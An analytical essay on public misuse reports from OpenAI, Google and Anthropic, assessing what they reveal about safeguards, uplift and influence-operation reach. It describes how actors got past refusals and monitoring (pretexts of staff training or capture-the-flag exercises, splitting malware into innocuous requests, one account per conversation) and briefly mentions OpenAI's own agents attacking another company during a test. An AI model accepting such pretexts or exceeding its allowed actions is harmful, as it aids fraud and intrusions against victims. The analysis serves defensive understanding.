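# What AI developers' misuse reports show about safeguards and capability

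## What misuse reports are and what they could show

A misuse report is an AI developer's public account of people it caught using its models against its rules. Security specialists also call it a threat-intelligence report. They use the term "threat actor" for whoever is behind a malicious operation, whether a state service, a criminal gang or one person working alone. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, publish the main series of these reports. Normally only the user and the developer can see a chatbot conversation, so outsiders have few other ways to learn how real offenders use these systems.

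OpenAI began publishing misuse reports in February 2024. In its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it counted more than 40 networks that it had disrupted and reported. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) followed in February. Tom's Hardware covered further bans from June and August 2026 in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*, and CNA covered a report of 8 October in *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

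Google's series, which began in January 2025, comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the company's team for tracking hackers. GTIG updated it that November with *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) and published further editions in February, May and September 2026. Hindustan Times, in *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, covered an edition subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Anthropic issued threat reports in March, August and November 2025. Its next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came ten months later and covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

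The three companies find misuse in different ways. OpenAI and Anthropic start mainly from activity on their own platforms. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) also draws on Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, whose staff investigate break-ins at other organisations (*GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, May 2026). GTIG's analysts can therefore discover attacks from the victim's side, including attacks in which the hackers used another developer's model.

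### What a case study contains

OpenAI describes each case under four headings: actor, behavior, completions and impact. "Actor" covers who was behind the accounts, as far as investigators can tell, and "behavior" covers what those people were trying to do. "Completions" are the model's outputs, such as a phishing email or a piece of code. In the hacking cases of October 2025, OpenAI mostly used "impact" to record its own response (it disabled the accounts and passed technical indicators to partners) and to judge whether the model had given the actor anything new, rather than to count victims.

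The entries are thin because the AI developer sees the conversation but seldom sees what the user does with the answer. OpenAI's investigators wrote that they could not independently verify any off-platform activity by one malware developer. OpenAI did estimate harm in the scam cases of February 2026, but its main evidence was what the scammers had typed, and a scammer reporting to his boss may exaggerate.

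GTIG ends its case descriptions with a "Mitigations" paragraph, which lists the accounts and projects that Google disabled and the changes it made to the model and its classifiers. Classifiers are separate automated systems that flag or block harmful prompts or answers. Anthropic gives each actor a GTG (Generative Threat Group) number and tries to estimate uplift, meaning the speed, scale or depth that the actor gained from AI. Reports can still lack basic figures. For example, CNA noted that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had banned in the two operations of October 2026.

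### From a prompt to a published case

Suppose a member of a small fraud crew opens a chatbot account. He asks for an email that appears to come from a regional bank and directs its customers to a copy of the bank's login page. The model refuses. He then claims to be a trainer who needs a sample phishing email for a staff course, and the model writes one. Over the next two weeks, he has the model translate the email into four languages and fix the fake page's code.

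His later requests look like ordinary office work. OpenAI says that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone" of prompts, such as translating a text or building a website, that can be innocent or abusive depending on context. A filter that judges one message at a time will probably let these through, so a developer has to look at the whole account to catch them. Anthropic explained in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that it does this with "hierarchical summarization", in which software summarizes each interaction and then analyses the summaries together for a pattern that no single message would reveal. Analysts also look for unusual spikes in an account's activity. *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older, undated Anthropic statement, describes rules and thresholds that trigger automatic action, with a queue of harder cases for human reviewers.

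The lead may also come from outside the company. A security firm might publish the address that sent the phishing emails, and the developer might find that someone had opened an account with the same address. At least one of OpenAI's October 2025 cases involved a match of this kind. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a web page on the team's work, lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources.

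Human investigators then review what the fraudster did and how and, where the evidence allows, identify him. Anthropic bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve its classifiers, policies and product safeguards. Finally, it shares the findings "when relevant" with governments, partner organisations or the public.

A developer would probably ban our fraudster but not publish the case. Anthropic's September 2026 report described its cases as the most notable and novel the company had identified, not as typical misuse, and a small crew using an old trick would not fit that description. Published cases therefore differ from most misuse in ways that bias any rate calculated from them.

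A ban also stops investigators from seeing what an actor does next. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), Ben Nimmo, the company's principal investigator, described an influence operation that lost its ChatGPT accounts and later turned up in a report by Anthropic, which had banned it too. He could not say where its operators went after that. An actor's move to another route when one closes is called displacement, and it limits what a ban can achieve.

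### Which safeguards leave a trace

Safeguards are everything a developer does to prevent misuse. They work in layers, and misuse reports show some layers far better than others.

| Layer | How it works | What readers of the reports can see |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | The developer blocks certain countries, fraudulent sign-ups or users it has not vetted | Only the people who got around them |
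| Trained refusal | The model declines a harmful request | Refusals to actors who kept trying, seldom the people who gave up |
| Real-time classifiers | Separate models scan the conversation and can trigger extra instructions to the main model or stop its answer | Mostly repairs that the developer made after a case |
| Monitoring | Software and staff look for patterns across conversations and accounts | The operations it caught, never those it missed |
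| Investigation and bans | Investigators trace the accounts and close them | Almost every case, since a ban usually ends it |

Early safeguards such as refusals work best on people who give up when refused, but these people rarely appear in published cases. Someone who asks for ransomware, is refused and leaves gives investigators very little to write about. The published cases are largely about actors who got past the early safeguards and stayed long enough for later ones to catch them. A collection of such cases will make refusals look weak and investigators look good, whatever the true balance is.

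How long the misuse lasts also matters. If the fraudster loses his account after two weeks, enforcement has succeeded, but only after two weeks in which refusal failed. Anthropic reports a larger, real case in which an attacker used a stolen API key (the credential that gives a company's software access to an AI model) for roughly three weeks to attack further organisations. A developer can truthfully say it disrupted such an operation, even though the disruption came after those organisations had been attacked.

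### Four levels of success

Whether an attacker "succeeded" depends on when success is judged. It is useful to distinguish four levels of success, and the invented phishing crew can pass through all of them.

1. The model gave the help asked for. The fraudster has his email, in good Dutch and Italian.
2. The product worked. The email gets through spam filters, and the fake page stores whatever visitors type into it.
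3. A target was harmed. A customer enters her password and loses €3,000.
4. The harm exceeded what the actor could have done without the model. The crew used to cheat ten people a month with its old templates, and now it cheats thirty.

The developer can observe level 1 directly in its logs. It can sometimes judge level 2 by examining the product. In 2025, for example, GTIG's analysts found PROMPTFLUX, a malware family designed to evade antivirus software by having Gemini rewrite the malware's code. They concluded that, in its state at the time, it could not compromise a victim's device or network. Judging level 3 usually requires evidence from the victim's side or trust in the attacker's own account. Level 4 is the hardest to judge because it requires estimating what the crew would have earned that month without the model.

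Developers ask the level 4 question in different ways. OpenAI asked in October 2025 whether its models had given hackers "novel capabilities" that they could not have obtained from public sources, and found no evidence that they had. Anthropic asks how much faster, wider or deeper an operation ran because of AI. The phishing crew gained no novel capability, since anyone can find a phishing template online or pay a translator, but it reached three times as many victims, which counts as uplift by Anthropic's measure. AI can therefore give attackers a good deal of uplift without giving them a novel capability, and OpenAI itself wrote that one group of hackers was seeking "incremental efficiency". For influence operations, where the harm is harder to define, OpenAI uses a separate six-step measure of spread, the Breakout Scale.

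The levels also do not always come in order. According to OpenAI, its model refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The same user later pasted in status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without the model. The safeguard held at level 1, but the operation apparently took place anyway. On that evidence, OpenAI's model contributed nothing to the planning, which is the most a refusal can ensure.

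### The success rate

The question that misuse reports might help to answer is this: does the success rate of real attackers rise or fall from one model generation to the next? The success rate is a fraction:

success rate = successful misuse attempts ÷ all misuse attempts, including those nobody detected

One can calculate this rate separately for each of the four levels, and the results may point in opposite directions. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on an older model, which helps in 200 of them, and 20 end with a victim. They make another 1,000 on its successor, which has better safeguards but is also more capable. It helps in only 100, but its help is more useful, and 40 end with a victim. The level 1 rate has halved, from 20% to 10%, while the level 3 rate has doubled, from 2% to 4%. A company that counts refusals would accurately report that its safeguards are improving, even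 as a bank that counts robbed customers accurately reports more harm.

Total harm depends on the number of attempts as well as the rate at which they succeed. If attempts triple while the success rate halves, the number of successes rises by half. If a report contains more cases, or more serious ones, the cause could be a higher success rate, a lower success rate with more attackers, or better detection.

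The measured success rate of misuse also depends on what counts as one attempt. The fraudster asked twice for his email and was refused once, so he succeeded on half his prompts, but a count of people would record him simply as a success. GTIG saw the same sequence in a hacker linked to China, whom Gemini refused until he claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking competition with artificial targets. When the model refused the openly malicious requests of the malware developer in OpenAI's October 2025 report, he asked instead for harmless-looking building blocks, which he then probably assembled elsewhere. OpenAI's statement that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests" is compatible with the man getting much of his code. Counting by operation seems closest to what a potential victim cares about, though it hides how much delay and trouble the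 safeguards cause the attacker.

The model generation can be uncertain too. Anthropic says in the overview of its September 2026 report that the cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but each of those names covers several generations. Some actors also use models from more than one company in a single operation, which makes it unclear which company's success rate a success should count toward.

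### Why laboratory tests are not enough

Developers can also test safeguards before criminals try to get around them. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it with requests that clearly violate its policies, with ambiguous requests and with long conversations. Other models grade the answers, and people check the grading. For cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic also runs uplift tests with government and industry partners. Unlike misuse reports, these tests have a known number of attempts, and testers can give the same requests to an old model and a new one. Developers can also fix the problems they find before anyone is hurt. For example, Anthropic's testers found that a tool that lets Claude operate a computer could help people produce and distribute spam, and the company built new detection methods and enforcement measures before launch.

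Real attackers have motives that a tester can only imitate, and some have more money and time than any test budget would cover. The Chinese campaigns that OpenAI described in February 2026 appeared to use at least hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts. A scam network in the same report had separate departments for finding targets and for talking to them. Attackers also steal access that a tester would be given, and they learn from what works. Once the hacker with the capture-the-flag story had seen it work, he kept using it for phishing and for other break-in tools. Testers can copy that story once GTIG publishes it, but it is much less certain that they would have thought of it first, or that they would think of the next one.

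Real attackers may also be less inventive than the ones testers imagine. Nimmo said in 2025 that the great majority of the operations he saw were existing ones that had fitted AI into their usual routine, and called the change so far "evolution rather than revolution". One group of Chinese-speaking hackers in OpenAI's October 2025 report discussed with the model the fine details of encrypting their malware's traffic, but then protected it with a simple key that never changed.

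## OpenAI's reports on hackers and scammers, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI began reporting publicly in February 2024, when it and Microsoft described five state-linked hacking groups, two linked to China and one each to Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had used OpenAI's models to look up public information, translate, find errors in code and write simple scripts. The Russian group, for example, asked about satellite communications and radar imaging. OpenAI closed the accounts and concluded that GPT-4 offered hackers only a limited, incremental gain over tools they already had.

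OpenAI reached much the same conclusion in October 2024, finding no sign that AI had helped anyone create substantially new malware. Its cases then included a Chinese group that had sent phishing emails to OpenAI's staff and Iranian hackers who had asked about industrial control equipment.

In February 2025 OpenAI argued that AI companies can see a part of an operation that others miss, because malicious actors use their models while still preparing it. Its best example was a small cluster of accounts, possibly linked to North Korea, whose users were debugging code. The code contained web addresses where the users had stored malware, and the security industry did not yet know about them. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several antivirus vendors now detect the malware.

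The same report described people who used false identities to get remote IT jobs, a scheme that other companies had linked to North Korea. They used ChatGPT to write CVs, invent referees and answer interview questions. After apparently being hired, they used it to do the work and to think up excuses for avoiding video calls. By June 2025, similar actors were running scripts that produced CVs in a loop. OpenAI banned dozens of accounts in the first round, but it said it saw only a small portion of the activity and could not judge the impact on its own.

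### ScopeCreep

One of the ten cases that OpenAI published in June 2025 concerned a Russian-speaking developer who had hidden malware in a fake copy of Crosshair-X, a tool that draws an aiming mark on a video-game player's screen. The fake copy was available in a public code repository. When a player ran it, the malware, which OpenAI named ScopeCreep, would fetch more files from the attacker's server, gain higher privileges on the Windows machine and steal passwords and login cookies from the browser. It would also notify the attacker of the new victim on Telegram.

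The developer was unusually careful with accounts. They signed up with a temporary email address, held one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another. Most of these conversations would have looked like ordinary programming problems, such as a web request that kept failing or a server that needed more robust software. Because no account built up a history, an AI company that monitors each account separately would have had very little evidence of misuse.

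OpenAI caught the activity anyway, through what it called its "scaled cyber abuse detection process", which it did not explain. When the malware crashed, the developer pasted the error report and the code into ChatGPT, which showed OpenAI's investigators the servers that controlled the malware.

ScopeCreep clearly reached level 1, since the model gave the requested help and OpenAI reported no refusal. It probably also reached level 2, because samples had appeared on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning, and OpenAI judged that the malware was likely active. Whether it reached level 3 is unknown. OpenAI saw no evidence of wide distribution, and the company hosting the code took the repository down, but OpenAI did not establish whether any player lost a password.

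On level 4, OpenAI thought the developer was trying to work faster and called the malware's abilities "not particularly novel". It did not estimate how long the work would have taken without ChatGPT or say how many accounts the developer used. The number of accounts would be the most useful figure for judging the safeguard, because a developer stopped after fifty small improvements, rather than three, may already have a finished product.

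The June report also covered accounts connected to two Chinese hacking groups, Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda. Many of their requests concerned routine system administration, but one user was researching how to have a language model read network scan results, write the next command, read the output and write another. OpenAI did not report that the user got this loop working. It found no evidence that its models had given either group anything unavailable from public sources.

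### The claim of October 2025

OpenAI generalized that finding in October 2025. It wrote in introducing that month's report that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster, not gain novel offensive capability". Google had said something similar about Gemini in January.

The claim about old playbooks is well supported, because prompts show fairly directly what a user is trying to do. One group of Chinese-speaking hackers wrote polite phishing emails posing as academics and conference organisers, as such groups did before chatbots. Some of its code overlapped with malware that security firms had already named. Scammers also kept to conventional methods, and OpenAI found that every scam operation it had banned that year used AI mainly to save effort. One operation, probably in Cambodia, filled a WhatsApp group with half a dozen fake investors chatting about their gains, after translating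 the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block.

There is less evidence on whether the models gave hackers new techniques, and it comes from three hacking cases from October and the two Panda groups from June. OpenAI's investigators compared the models' output with publicly documented techniques and found nothing beyond them. This is a reasonable way to assess the code in the logs, but it doesn't cover anything the hackers may have built from that code elsewhere.

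OpenAI acknowledged several gaps in what it could see. It found no evidence that its models had produced the malware used in a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions, but thought the same people might have been using ChatGPT while preparing attacks on other platforms. A Chinese-speaking group was looking into automating mass phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and OpenAI could not confirm whether the group went ahead. OpenAI might not be able to tell from its logs whether either group had combined harmless-looking pieces into something new.

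OpenAI also made the claim more strongly about one group than about the others. It "found no evidence" of novel capabilities for the Russian-speaking and Korean-speaking hackers, but said its model "did not introduce novel offensive capabilities" for the Chinese-speaking group. The cautious wording fits better, since investigators had seen only the accounts they managed to find. They also described the Chinese-speaking group as "technically competent but unsophisticated", so the case provides little evidence of what a more skilled group could do with the same model.

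### Scam operations in 2026

None of the seven cases in the February 2026 report was about malware or breaking into computers. Two were scams that very likely came from Cambodia. In the first, which OpenAI named "Date Bait", social media ads for a fake dating agency led Indonesian men to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent them to Telegram, where human scammers and automated software pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks". In daily reports, the scammers gave each target a "kill" value, an estimate of how much money they could take from him at the end.

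OpenAI was inconsistent about how much harm the network did. It introduced the network as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". In its impact assessment, it said only that the scammers may have been interacting with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, and that it could not verify this. Many of those targets may never have paid. OpenAI also converted one demand for 20.5 million rupiah into $12,000, when at the exchange rate then it was closer to $1,200.

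The other scam, "False Witness", targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as lawyers from at least six fake firms and charged upfront fees, supposedly to recover the lost money. Some outside evidence supports this account, because the FBI and at least one impersonated law firm had issued public warnings about the scam. The warnings make it much more likely that real people were harmed, but they don't show how much ChatGPT contributed.

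OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on 31 July, describes a single network that OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. The network was probably based in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. Some of its workers used fake dating profiles to build trust and then proposed investments in cryptocurrency or gold. Others offered invented gambling bonuses or posed as police officers collecting fines. They generated images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations to make their stories believable.

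The network also used ChatGPT for administrative work, such as keeping records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not determine any individual's circumstances, but it pointed out that people who carry out scams can also be victims of trafficking. The term "threat actor" may therefore be a poor description of some of these users.

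The Poipet network obtained a wide range of help from the model (level 1). OpenAI mentions no refusals, even though a forged passport is much harder to pass off as innocent than a translation. The model's output was evidently good enough to keep conversations with targets going (level 2). Level 3 is likely but unconfirmed. Users' conversations referred to individual victims who had lost thousands of dollars, and the scammers' communications suggested hundreds of targets, but OpenAI could not verify the losses and did not know the total.

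OpenAI did not attempt a level 4 estimate, and it gave no figure for what the network took in before it used ChatGPT. It also did not say how many accounts it had banned or how long the network had been using them.

### Whether "novel" is the right test

After October 2025, OpenAI did not repeat the claim about novel capability in the executive summary of its February 2026 report or in the July scam case. The claim is also missing from the June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which covers two Chinese influence operations and no hackers or scammers. The closest later statement is in the February report, which said that AI-generated content did not seem to be the "decisive factor" in how much attention scams and influence operations attracted. Paid advertising and the popularity of the accounts that posted the content seemed to matter more.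 This finding is about audiences and does not address what hackers can do.

I would not read this as a retraction. OpenAI simply stopped publishing the kind of case that would test the claim.

Hackers were still using AI in 2026, as Google's and Anthropic's reports from that year show. OpenAI may have caught fewer of them, chosen to publish other cases or lost sight of hackers who moved to other models.

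In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), the security specialist Bruce Schneier called OpenAI's June 2025 report a "brief window" because he expected threat actors to be running models on their own machines within a year, where developers couldn't see them. This was too strong as a general forecast, since scammers and propagandists were still using ChatGPT in 2026. But OpenAI's reports would miss anyone who had switched to running models locally, so they cannot show how far he was right.

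Novelty matters because defenders already have some protection against known techniques but may have none against new ones. It also matters when a company decides whether to release a model, because withholding the model achieves less if the same help is available in public manuals.

The test is close to useless for fraud, though, because OpenAI could truthfully report no novel capability even if scammers used an old technique to defraud many more people, like the phishing crew in the earlier example.

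The test has a weakness when applied to hacking, too, because finding "publicly available" information, understanding it and making it work takes skill and time. OpenAI wrote that the Chinese-speaking hackers had sought fewer language errors, faster routine coding and quicker fixes when something failed. All of these save time, and the group can then attack more organisations. Anthropic argued in September 2026 that attackers who work faster and against more targets with fewer resources posed a greater risk than AI that develops exploits at scale. Anthropic's measure, uplift, is closer to what victims experience. OpenAI has acknowledged gains in speed but has not published a measure of them.

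### What the count covers, and the change of format

OpenAI's October 2025 count of over 40 networks combines influence operations, scams, hacking and government surveillance. It excludes networks that OpenAI banned without publishing the case, so it partly depends on how much OpenAI chose to publish.

The size of a "network" also varies widely. One of the February 2026 cases involved a single ChatGPT account, while The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reported that OpenAI had linked more than 15,000 accounts to one campaign of distillation, the use of a model's answers to copy its abilities. Some networks also came back after a ban, and OpenAI did not say whether it counted them again. The total is therefore not a measure of how common misuse is, let alone a success rate.

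The October report contains one figure that resembles a rate, OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them. OpenAI did not explain how it made this estimate, which must either leave out the scammers it had not recognised or guess at their use. "Up to" also makes the figure an upper limit.

Until February 2026, OpenAI mostly published collections of unrelated cases, with an executive summary of the trends across them. In mid-2026 it moved to shorter publications about one case or one theme. The June report paired two Chinese influence operations, and the Poipet case followed in July. In August OpenAI reported on a Russian influence operation, which Paganini (2026) covered in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. It published the distillation case on 30 September. The 8 October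 report, which CNA covered, again joined two cases, one Russian and one Iranian, because both relied on false fronts.

OpenAI has also reissued older material in the new format. *Cyber Operation* (2025) republishes the October 2025 case of the Russian-speaking malware developer on its own page, and pages with the same main title cover the Chinese-speaking phishing group and the Korean-speaking hackers. Each page has a note about its origin, but someone counting pages could easily count these cases twice.

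Shorter publications could reach defenders sooner, although OpenAI disrupted the Poipet network "earlier this year" and did not publish until the end of July. But readers lose the regular comparison across cases. The collections were a natural place for statements such as "no novel offensive capability", and readers could easily notice when the next edition omitted one. OpenAI has no particular reason to say in a page about one scam compound whether hackers are getting more out of its models.

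The reports are least informative about the newest models. As of early October 2026, OpenAI appears to have published no misuse case that names GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Two recent posts listed on OpenAI's *Security* page cover subjects other than criminal misuse. The September post is about Astra's critical capabilities and safeguards, and the August post is about the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's own agents attacked another company during a test.

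People may still have misused these models. Cases can take months to appear, and in the hacking and scam cases described here, OpenAI names only "ChatGPT" or "our models". The Poipet scammers could have used any version that ChatGPT offered them in the first half of 2026. Without version names, nobody outside OpenAI can match its cases to model generations or tell whether a newer model refused more often than its predecessor.

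## OpenAI's ratings of how far influence operations spread

Influence operations are covert attempts to sway public debate or political decisions. OpenAI usually ends its account of an operation by rating it from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, the only outcome measure that recurs in its reports. Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020 as head of investigations at Graphika, a firm that analyses social media, and later joined OpenAI.

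Researchers watching a live influence operation cannot tell whether it has changed anyone's mind, and they rarely know what its organisers wanted. But they can follow its message as it spreads, and a message has to reach people before it can persuade them. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) therefore rates operations by their spread. Researchers first look for the "insertion point", the community where the operation planted its message, and then for any "breakout", when other people carry the message into a new community. An operation's category depends on how far these breakouts go.

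| Category | What has to happen | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The message stays in one community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and died within hours |
| 2 | It breaks out on a single platform, or appears on several without breaking out | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
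| 3 | It breaks out on several platforms, but mainstream media ignore it | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
| 4 | Mainstream media report or quote it | An Iranian operation's false story about Qatar's World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | A politician, celebrity or other prominent person amplifies it | The musician Roger Waters calling Syria's White Helmets rescue group fake |
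| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence | Russia's leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016, after which senior party staff resigned |

A rating describes one moment, so an operation's rating can rise and later fall. Critical attention can also count toward the rating, because an article debunking a false story may spread it to people who hadn't seen it.

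Category 6 differs from the others because a call for violence is enough, even if nobody responds. In May 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and told demonstrators to bring their guns. Fewer than a dozen people came to one and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo still put the operation in Category 6, because anyone who had discovered it beforehand would have needed to act at once. He meant the scale partly to help decide which operations need attention first.

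### The ratings since 2024

The table below covers 15 of the roughly 30 influence operations that OpenAI described between May 2024 and October 2026. Most of the operations left out date from August 2024 to October 2025. The May 2024 figure comes from Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. The rating for Data Center Bandwagon comes from SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, the one for the International Burke Institute from Paganini, and those for October 2026 from Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. The rest come from OpenAI's publications.

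| Reported | Operation and likely origin | Category | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations | 2 at most | – |
| October 2024 | Stop News (Russia) | 3 | Apparent "information partnerships" |
| October 2025 | Nine emdash Line (China) | 2 | Many platforms, almost no outside engagement |
| February 2026 | Trolling Stone (several countries) | Low 4 | Articles on Argentine news sites |
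| February 2026 | No Bell (Russia) | Low 4 | Articles on African news sites |
| February 2026 | Fish Food (Russia) | High 3 | Wide spread on social media, no mainstream coverage |
| June 2026 | Data Center Bandwagon (China) | 1 | Little traction |
| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs (China) | 1 | One platform, little or no engagement |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute (Russia) | Low 3 | Several platforms, some signs of a genuine audience |
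| October 2026 | Dark Clark (Russia) | 5 | Public comment by politicians in several countries |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines (Iran) | 4 for articles, 2 for comments | Nearly 100 articles in real outlets, few reactions to comments |

The highest rating rises from 2 to 5, but this is weak evidence that operations spread further as models improved, because the highest rating in a growing collection can only rise or stay the same. The two campaigns of June 2026 also received the lowest rating on the scale.

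Some ratings are also based on little evidence. OpenAI (2025) revisited Stop News about a year after rating it a 3. By then, the operation's main X account had 172 followers, and none of the account's posts had more than four retweets. The operation's YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had re-shared them or that the media had cited them.

OpenAI's standard for Category 4 also seems broader than the one in Nimmo's paper. Nimmo defined traditional media as outlets that do not mainly publish online, such as newspapers and broadcasters. OpenAI counted placements on news websites, some of which may have no print edition or broadcast channel. However, it placed Trolling Stone and No Bell at the low end of Category 4.

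### Who carried the message

A higher category doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. Trolling Stone defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and most posts got fewer than ten reactions, but OpenAI put it in Category 4 because regional news outlets published some of its articles. Fish Food wrote for Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI put it in Category 3 because mainstream outlets did not pick up its material.

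Fish Food also provides the best evidence for OpenAI's view that an account's popularity matters more to reach than AI-written content does. One user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827. This is only one batch, but the same model wrote all six tweets at the same time.

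No Bell reached news readers through an invented scholar. Its operator, probably in Russia, used ChatGPT to write long articles about African politics. Many appeared under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no credible evidence that he existed. The operation's largest known Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers, so, as with Trolling Stone, it found a better audience through editors who published its articles than through its own pages.

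The Iranian operation Bogus Bylines used the same route with seven fictitious journalists. Its operators used ChatGPT to refine articles about the US-Iran conflict and to draft emails pitching them to editors. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated the articles between July 2025 and October 2026, according to CNA. Fluent English probably helped, so the model may have contributed more to this operation's reach than to Fish Food's. But influence operations used fake journalists before ChatGPT existed, and Nimmo's paper mentions an earlier Iranian operation that used them to get interviews.

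OpenAI rated Bogus Bylines' articles and comments separately, which is more informative than a single rating. The operators could generate comments in batches, but the comments got little engagement. Trolling Stone had a similar gap between its comments and its articles, yet OpenAI gave it one rating, based on the articles.

### Dark Clark

Dark Clark is the first operation OpenAI has put in Category 5. Its Russian operators ran a supposed research body, the Social Research Center, through a persona called "Mia Clark". They hired researchers in Latin America, paid their salaries and directed their work. OpenAI believes the researchers did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the centre published more than 60 articles, many with original research.

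At least some of the official attention came from cruder work. During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators spread a forged recording of a state water company employee saying that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian article based on NBC News reporting. In Peru, the operators posed as education officials and told schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. They claimed that some schools sent back photographs. OpenAI confirmed that media outlets published articles about the events, and one article prompted a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

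A government that denies a hoax also publicises it, so counting denials is consistent with how Nimmo treats hostile attention. But readers can't tell from a rating of 5 whether politicians believed the story or rejected it.

It's harder to say how much ChatGPT contributed. The operators used it to translate and edit material and to write reports for their superiors. CNA says they also used it for public-facing content. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* lists fake documents and audio scripts among the campaign's materials, but doesn't specify how much ChatGPT wrote. Local employees seem to have produced most of the research centre's original content, and news outlets and officials gave the operation much of its audience.

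A Category 5 rating therefore need not mean that OpenAI's safeguards failed badly, but it doesn't show that they worked either, because the model did help the operators (level 1). The same operation would have received the same rating if its staff had used a different chatbot or none at all. Russian and Iranian operations reached Category 4 and above before ChatGPT existed, and the scale can't be used to estimate how far a current operation would have spread without AI (level 4).

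The operators' own reports are a poor guide to their success, because the operators had ChatGPT look for local events that they could claim as their own work, whether or not they had played any part in them.

### The refusal in China's "cyber special operations"

OpenAI gave no rating to the case in which refusal matters most, the campaign against Japan's prime minister by a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The target, Sanae Takaichi, had not yet taken office in mid-October 2025, when the user asked ChatGPT for help. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The user's plan had six parts:

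- posting and amplifying negative comments about her;
- attacking her position on immigration, with complaints to politicians from people posing as foreign residents;
- stirring up complaints about the cost of living;
- accusing her of far-right leanings;
- directing anger at American tariffs;
- praising conditions in Inner Mongolia.

After the refusal, the user paused until the end of the month and then asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign. The report covered all six themes except Inner Mongolia. It claimed that the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched several hashtags, including one that meant "right-wing symbiont".

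OpenAI's investigators searched for this hashtag and found small numbers of posts on X, the blogging site Blogspot and the art site Pixiv. Many of the accounts had been created in late October. Almost nobody had seen the posts. The YouTube videos had at most four views each, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. Under Nimmo's definitions, the visible part of the campaign would probably be a Category 2.

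The refusal delayed the campaign by two weeks at most and left its outline largely intact. According to the user's other reports, teams in the same province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese open-weight models that people can run on their own computers without the developer monitoring their use. OpenAI could not confirm this and did not establish that another model had finished the plan. The user already had a detailed outline, and an organisation with hundreds of staff could have completed it without AI.

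The refusal probably doesn't explain the campaign's poor results, either. It may have deprived the operators of some help with language, since by November they were using a more idiomatic Japanese version of their hashtag. But it's more likely that videos got only four views because the operators' accounts had no real following and platforms were removing them quickly.

In May 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* said that safety design had "in many cases" prevented threat actors from generating the content they wanted. The Takaichi case supports that claim only at level 1.

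A stricter model can leave its developer knowing less about what its refusals achieved. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign but helped with status reports on the wider programme, and OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead only because the user kept returning for editing. If the model had refused those requests too, the programme would have had less administrative help, but OpenAI might never have found out.

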